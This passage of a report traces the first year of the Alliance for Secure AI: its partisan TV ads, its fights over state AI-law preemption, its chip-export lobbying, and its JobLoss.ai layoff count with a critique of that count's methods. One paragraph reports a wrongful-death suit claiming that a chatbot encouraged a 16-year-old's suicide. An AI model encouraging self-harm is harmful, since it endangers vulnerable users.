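The Alliance began with publicity, the work its staff knew best, and took on lobbying and data collection later. On 30 June 2025, less than four weeks after the launch, it started a six-figure television campaign in the Washington area. By the following June it also had a lobbying affiliate, a weekly policy newsletter and a running count of layoffs linked to AI. The influence of these activities is hard to judge because many other groups were working on the same questions.

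### Two advertisements for two audiences

The conservative advertisement ran on Fox News and Newsmax. It included a clip from Senator Ted Cruz's podcast in which Cruz asked Elon Musk for the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk put them at about 20 percent. Steve Bannon then warned that technology companies' productivity gains meant eliminating tech workers. The other advertisement, for MSNBC and CNN, showed Ezra Klein predicting that AI would disrupt labor markets more than anything before it. Senator Bernie Sanders then told viewers that their jobs would be gone in 10 or 15 years.

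The Hill called the two versions a nod to the partisan divides that the group hoped to overcome. The group probably reasoned that people judge a warning partly by who gives it. A Newsmax viewer who would switch off Sanders might listen to Bannon make nearly the same point. The drawback is that neither audience saw the two men agree, which was the most unusual thing the group had to show. Someone who watched only Fox News would not have learned from the Alliance that a socialist senator shared Bannon's worry.

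Three of the four warnings were about jobs, and only Musk's was about human extinction. The Alliance's later emphasis on work and wages therefore had a precedent in its first month. Running the campaign in Washington suggests that it was aimed more at lawmakers, their staff and journalists than at the ordinary voters Steinhauser said others had neglected.

### The ban on state AI laws

Cruz was an odd choice for the first advertisement, because he was then leading the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI. Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority only if its clauses deal with federal money, so Cruz turned the House's ten-year ban into a funding condition. A state that kept enforcing its AI laws would lose access to certain broadband grants. A late deal to shorten the ban to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 to 1.

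The Alliance had opposed the ban, but it deserves little credit for the vote. Its advertisements had been on the air for one day, while governors, state attorneys general and populist conservatives had been fighting the ban for weeks. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition to it, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

In the autumn, Republican leaders in the House tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill. Legis1, a site that covers lobbying, noted that Congress had rejected such a ban twice in 2025. Meanwhile, 38 states enacted AI laws that year.

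On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The Alliance opposed the order as well. Two days before Trump signed it, The Verge had published the interview in which Steinhauser warned Republicans that voters would hold them responsible for AI's effects on the economy.

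The lobbying affiliate registered in Virginia on the same day, according to VPAP. The timing is probably a coincidence, but registering there made sense for a group with few prospects in Congress. As long as federal lawmakers passed neither a ban nor rules of their own, new AI laws were most likely to come from the states.

### Columns, interviews and disputes with companies

Between the two fights over state laws, the Alliance worked mainly through the press. In July, USA Today ran Hornberger's column on Palantir under a headline warning that AI could surveil American citizens and that the government was "in on it". The subject suited the Alliance's two audiences, because libertarians and liberals both had reasons to dislike a surveillance contractor.

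In September the Alliance opposed another proposal from Cruz, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal rules that impeded their products. It also criticized Meta and OpenAI for failing to prevent harm to children. That complaint had become much more prominent over the summer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had taken his own life in April, were suing OpenAI for wrongful death, and his father told senators that a chatbot had encouraged him. Hornberger told Woolf that "a lot of people are waking up to this, and they're not happy".

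In October Steinhauser told TechCrunch that OpenAI was using subpoenas to intimidate nonprofits that had criticized it. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Musk and wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Steinhauser had raised the issue a month earlier in Townhall, where he praised nonprofits for scrutinizing Silicon Valley "despite [their] underdog status" and wrote that the fight might already be lost if skeptics failed to "unite and rally the public".

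In nearly all of this work, the Alliance was commenting on other people's news. This is a normal, inexpensive way for a small group to get quoted, but it gave journalists no reason to call the Alliance rather than another group with similar views.

### Lobbying Congress

In its report for the last quarter of 2025, Alliance for Secure AI Action named three lobbyists, Steinhauser, Parikh and Knapp, who worked on seven measures.

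| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check the location of exported advanced chips, to catch smuggling |
| SAFE Chips Act | Block for 30 months the sale to China and other adversaries of chips more powerful than those already allowed |
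| RESTRICT Act | Tighten export controls on advanced chips |
| GUARD Act | Bar minors from AI companion chatbots and require age checks |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department |
| National Defense Authorization Act | Set defense policy for the year; lawmakers often attach unrelated provisions |

Chip exports dominate the list. They also partly explain the Alliance's interest in the defense bill, because senators had added the GAIN AI Act, a chip export measure, to their version. The final text included neither that measure nor the ban on state AI laws, so the Alliance got one of the two results it presumably wanted. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than it could before. The administration decides which chips companies may export, but the three lobbyists reported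 contacting only the House and Senate.

The jobs bill suited the group. Its sponsors were Senator Hawley, whom Steinhauser had praised, and Senator Warner, Parikh's former employer. The bill would also produce official figures on a question the Alliance soon tried to answer from news reports.

Three lobbyists were a very small presence. In *Generative Influence* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen counted 1,448 lobbyists working on AI in 2025 for software and services companies alone. They made up 30 percent of all AI lobbyists, which implies a total of about 4,800. It also found that AI lobbying had grown by 265 percent in three years.

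The Alliance may have hired outside lobbyists in 2026. A lobbying report that Clay White signed in July 2026 lists the same seven measures in the same order and describes the work in the same words, with one spelling mistake corrected. It even lists the old defense bill, although Congress had finished with that year's version in December. Most likely, the affiliate hired White's firm and the firm reused the affiliate's text. If so, the list is a poor guide to what the firm discussed with lawmakers that spring. The hire would also have given the Alliance the Republican contacts that its own policy staff lacked, because White and his two colleagues on the report had all worked in Republican offices or held office as Republicans. One of the colleagues, Chris Stewart, was a congressman from Utah until 2023.

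### A newsletter and a count of layoffs

The Alliance's weekly newsletter for policymakers, *The Alliance AI Brief*, covers state as well as federal rules. No subscriber figures have surfaced.

JobLoss.ai gave the Alliance its own count of layoffs for journalists to cite. The website, launched in March 2026 according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*, adds up layoffs since 1 January 2025 in which AI was a material factor. According to *Three tools that measure AI's impact on the job market* (Michalewski, 2026), the Alliance collects reports from news organizations such as the Associated Press, Reuters and CNBC, and puts each layoff in one of three classes. A layoff is "explicit" if the company itself cited AI or automation in an official statement, "blamed" if credible media identified AI as the main cause, and "mixed" if AI came up alongside other reasons for restructuring. Visitors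 can look at single layoffs or company totals, and people who have lost their jobs to AI can send in their accounts.

The published layoff totals are hard to reconcile. Michalewski saw a figure of just over 68,000 for the United States, apparently in March. Wikipedia gave more than 127,000 as of April, but the figure for June was only "more than 125,000", although a running total should not fall. The larger numbers may include layoffs abroad, which would explain the jump after March. The later drop could be because the Alliance removed some entries or an editor misdated a figure. A quoted total needs its date and the countries it covers.

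The best comparison is with the count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts announced by American employers and the reasons they give. According to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), the firm attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025 and 101,743 in the first half of 2026, or about 157,000 altogether. That is well above the Alliance's total for the same 18 months. The Alliance's count was therefore not unusually high, even though it accepted journalists' judgments as well as companies' own statements. Its reliance on news coverage probably explains some of the gap, since small layoffs often go unreported.

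Both counts share a weakness, since someone has to decide whether AI caused a layoff. A company may blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales or earlier overhiring, because investors like to hear about efficiency. Another may replace workers with software and call it restructuring to avoid bad publicity. The first makes the total too high and the second makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

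Challenger's own figures show how much the count of AI job cuts depends on the reason employers give. *Challenger Report June 2025* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) attributed 20,000 cuts in the first half of 2025 to "technological updates", a category that includes automation, but only 75 explicitly to AI. By the end of the year, the AI total was almost 55,000. AI systems improved over those months, but not by enough to explain so large an increase, so employers must also have become much more willing to name AI as the reason.

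The "mixed" class is also hard to count. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs and mentions both AI and falling demand, outsiders can't tell how many of those cuts to attribute to AI, and counting all of them would overstate its role. Founder Reports includes a company in its own tracker only if the company itself has linked the cuts to AI, a rule that would exclude the Alliance's entire "blamed" class. None of these trackers subtracts jobs that AI creates, so they can't show whether total employment has gone up or down.

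An opinion article in The New York Times used the Alliance's figure of 120,000, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a site that publishes compliance briefings. The site's editors left the figure out of their own analysis because they could not independently verify it.

Steinhauser was less careful with numbers in his own writing. In The Washington Times in April, Steinhauser (2026) wrote that AI "could destroy an estimated 300 million jobs around the world". The figure matches a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of how much work was exposed to automation, but the bank expected AI to assist most of the affected workers rather than replace them. If that was his source, he presented an estimate of exposure as a forecast of losses. His claim that the subject had become a daily topic on Capitol Hill was better supported. Other AI safety groups had taken it up too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety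 Newsletter #70* called it plausible that more than a fifth of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area would be laid off within the year.

### A federal minimum

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI law that favored light regulation. The same month, a coalition of conservative groups and child safety advocates launched the Alliance for a Better Future to push for tougher rules, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). It is separate from the Alliance for Secure AI. Its arrival helped Steinhauser's cause but made his group less distinctive, since another group was now organizing conservatives on the issue.

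Axios named Amy Kremer, another leading Tea Party organizer, among those who joined him in signing the May letter to Trump. He seems to have drawn on people he had known for more than 15 years.

The dispute over state laws returned to Congress on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override many of them. The Alliance responded that Congress should set a federal floor, meaning a national minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage. A floor would leave AI companies subject to the differing state rules that they wanted Congress to remove, whereas a ceiling would bar states from requiring more than the federal rule.

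This position was more developed than the Alliance's a year earlier, when it was mainly trying to stop a ban. It also fit the group's praise that month for AI safety measures proposed in Florida, which a floor would let the state keep. But the Alliance was again one of several groups speaking out. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's district, asking her constituents to call her and sign a petition. State lawmakers, civil society groups and thousands of Massachusetts voters had already objected to her plans.

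### Growth and reach

The clearest measure of the Alliance's growth is its staff, which had reached ten people, including Steinhauser, by March 2026. The only public indication of how much it spent is the "six-figure" price of its first advertisements, which could be anywhere from $100,000 to almost $1 million.

The group also reached a wider range of publications. Steinhauser's first columns appeared in Townhall, a conservative site. By December he had given a long interview to The Verge, and Time had mentioned him in its Person of the Year article about the leaders of the AI industry. Audience figures are missing for the advertisements, the newsletter and JobLoss.ai. International Business Times described the Alliance as "already making waves" in 2025, but the phrase is promotional and doesn't measure the group's reach.

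The best sign that the Alliance affected what other people said about AI is the use of its layoff count in The New York Times. Showing that it influenced policy would take more specific evidence, such as a lawmaker who credited it with changing a vote or a bill that adopted its wording, and none has surfaced for the first year.

On 12 November 2026, after its first year, the Alliance and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The four groups rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger of catastrophe (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).
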